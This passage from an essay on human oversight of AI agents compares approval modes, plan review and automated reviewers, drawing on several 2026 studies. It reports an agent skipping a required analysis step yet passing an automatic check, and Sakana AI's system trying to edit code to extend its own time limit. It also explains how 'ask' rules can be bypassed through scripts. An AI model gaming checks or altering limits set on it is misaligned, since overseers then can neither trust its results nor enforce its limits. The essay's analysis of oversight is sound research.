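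Users chose their own mode, and the percentages refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 10 of every 1,000 sessions with manual approval but 30 of every 1,000 in auto mode, perhaps because people leave auto mode running on longer tasks. Serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. If the pipeline flags both kinds equally often, the rate of such harm is about 60% lower in auto mode. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates, so either case is possible.

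The model that graded the sessions also had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for each action, and it could have misread consent in the same way that automated reviewers do. To find out whether auto mode itself reduces harm, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random to users with similar work.

### Whether people judge better when they see fewer requests

Sending people just the remaining requests makes sense only if they judge those requests well. Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant tested this on a small scale. One group of 44 participants used an automated reviewer that allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all 7 actions that went beyond the task and only 3 that were necessary.

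Participants who received fewer requests still approved 46.1% of the actions beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on all 18. They spent less time deciding overall, an average of 120 seconds compared with 142, but there is no sign that fewer requests made them stricter. Eighteen requests in about two minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone who answers hundreds a day.

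Yan's third group, whose participants wrote their own rules beforehand, blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action. Yan added some participants to the third group without random assignment, but the difference was 25 points among participants who joined before then. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

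Participants mostly chose "ask", so many of these rules settled nothing in advance. Just 10 of 35 chose "never" for letting the assistant read private data, although no task required it and "never" would have blocked only overreach. Participants did not know what would come up that day, so keeping the option open may have seemed sensible.

Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the system could offer a rule that covers only that recipient. The system would still ask for approval before messaging anyone new.

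### Approving a plan instead of each step

Following an agent step by step can cancel out the benefit of having one. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* felt that doing so turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Reviewing a plan instead lets the user make one decision about many steps before any of them takes effect.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. People may examine plans more closely, as Anthropic infers, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan covered 16 actions and the user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would object to something in 39% of plans without paying any more attention.

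Better evidence comes from *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites. It compared four strategies that differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, people's success in intervening did not improve as much.

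In terms of the formula, planning seems to reduce the number of harmful actions more than it raises q. That is still useful, because a harmful action that the agent never attempts needs no reviewer. It also means that approving a plan is a poor replacement for checks during the work. A stop button does not help people recognise that a risky moment needs their judgement, and Chen and colleagues found that intervention depended partly on that recognition.

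Experienced programmers already do much of their oversight before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Before a task, some configured the agent in detail, and one kept a list of things it must never delete, while others accepted the default settings. Many drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately.

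The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers suggest that small tasks made watching less necessary, since the agent finished quickly and the developer could check the result. One developer also found that redirecting an agent partway through a task didn't work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. If this is common, a correction helps more before the work starts than halfway through.

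Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews show how a group of heavy users worked in 2025, but not how often their methods prevented harm. They also show a risk in relying on plans: several developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent later did. One looked at the plan and the final result but didn't care what the agent did in between.

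### When the work departs from the plan

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case in which that habit would have failed. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory for the research organisation Data & Society. In one of the laboratory's test tasks, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The expected method was to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group.

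By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed the automatic check. Someone who reviewed only the expected plan and the result would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the substitution when they traced how the agent had reached its answer. Passi took part in both this study and the developer interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence about plans. But the example doesn't depend on interpretation, since the agent plainly skipped a required step.

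A well-chosen check can reveal some departures quickly. For another task, a researcher looked at a plot of the movement of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately as the fly walks, so a glance can show that the agent is analysing the wrong data. But if the agent misaligns two files by one video frame, the plot still looks right even though every label is attached to the wrong moment.

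A more detailed plan gives the agent less freedom to depart from it but takes the user longer to write. The laboratory debated how much of the scientific method to put into its instructions, because the agent had to invent parts of the method if they said too little, and the scientists ended up doing the difficult part themselves if they said too much. The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had the same problem, and often couldn't tell in advance how much detail an agent needed.

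An agent may also ignore a limit set in advance. Passi and Singh recount that Sakana AI, a company, built a system to automate research and gave the system a time limit for experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Budgets and permissions need to be enforced by software that the agent cannot change.

A plan can settle whether the user has authorised an action if it is specific enough. In the branch case, a plan to "tidy up old branches" would be as vague as the original request, and an automated reviewer might take the user's approval of it as consent to almost anything. A plan that lists the 14 branches and states that the agent will delete them from the shared server lets the user approve or reject that deletion before it happens. The user's approval still wouldn't settle whether the user may delete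 a colleague's unfinished work, and it wouldn't cover a fifteenth branch that the agent finds later.

### How to divide the decisions

The evidence favours dividing decisions by what would settle each one, and reserving extra human review for the greatest possible harm.

| Situation | Who decides | What the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| A stated rule forbids the action, and the flag contains all the facts | Software blocks it | A reason returned to the agent, and a way to correct a bad rule |
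| The action is routine and easy to undo | Software allows it | A record and a tested way to undo it |
| Facts about the effects are missing | An automated reviewer, after software has gathered them | A test run or a report of the effects |
| The user's permission is unclear | The user | A specific question, if possible before the work starts |
| The policy does not cover the case | Whoever owns the policy | A recorded decision that can become a rule |
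| The action could do very great or irreversible harm | A person, even if an automated reviewer would allow it | Time to decide, evidence of the effects, and few other requests |

This division sends each ambiguous flag to somebody who can resolve it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This suits actions that do little damage if the user doesn't respond, but for an irreversible action it would treat a lack of response as approval.

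The last row matches Anthropic's advice. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It had already acknowledged in its engineering post that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. Users who had switched approvals off had the most to gain.

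To follow this advice, the software has to detect which changes are high-stakes. An "ask" rule can send matching commands to a person, but if it matches only their wording, it will miss the same change made through a script. The person also needs to see the command's effects. In the earlier database migration, the user had asked for the exact command that deleted three tables, and a careful reviewer who saw only that command would probably have approved it.
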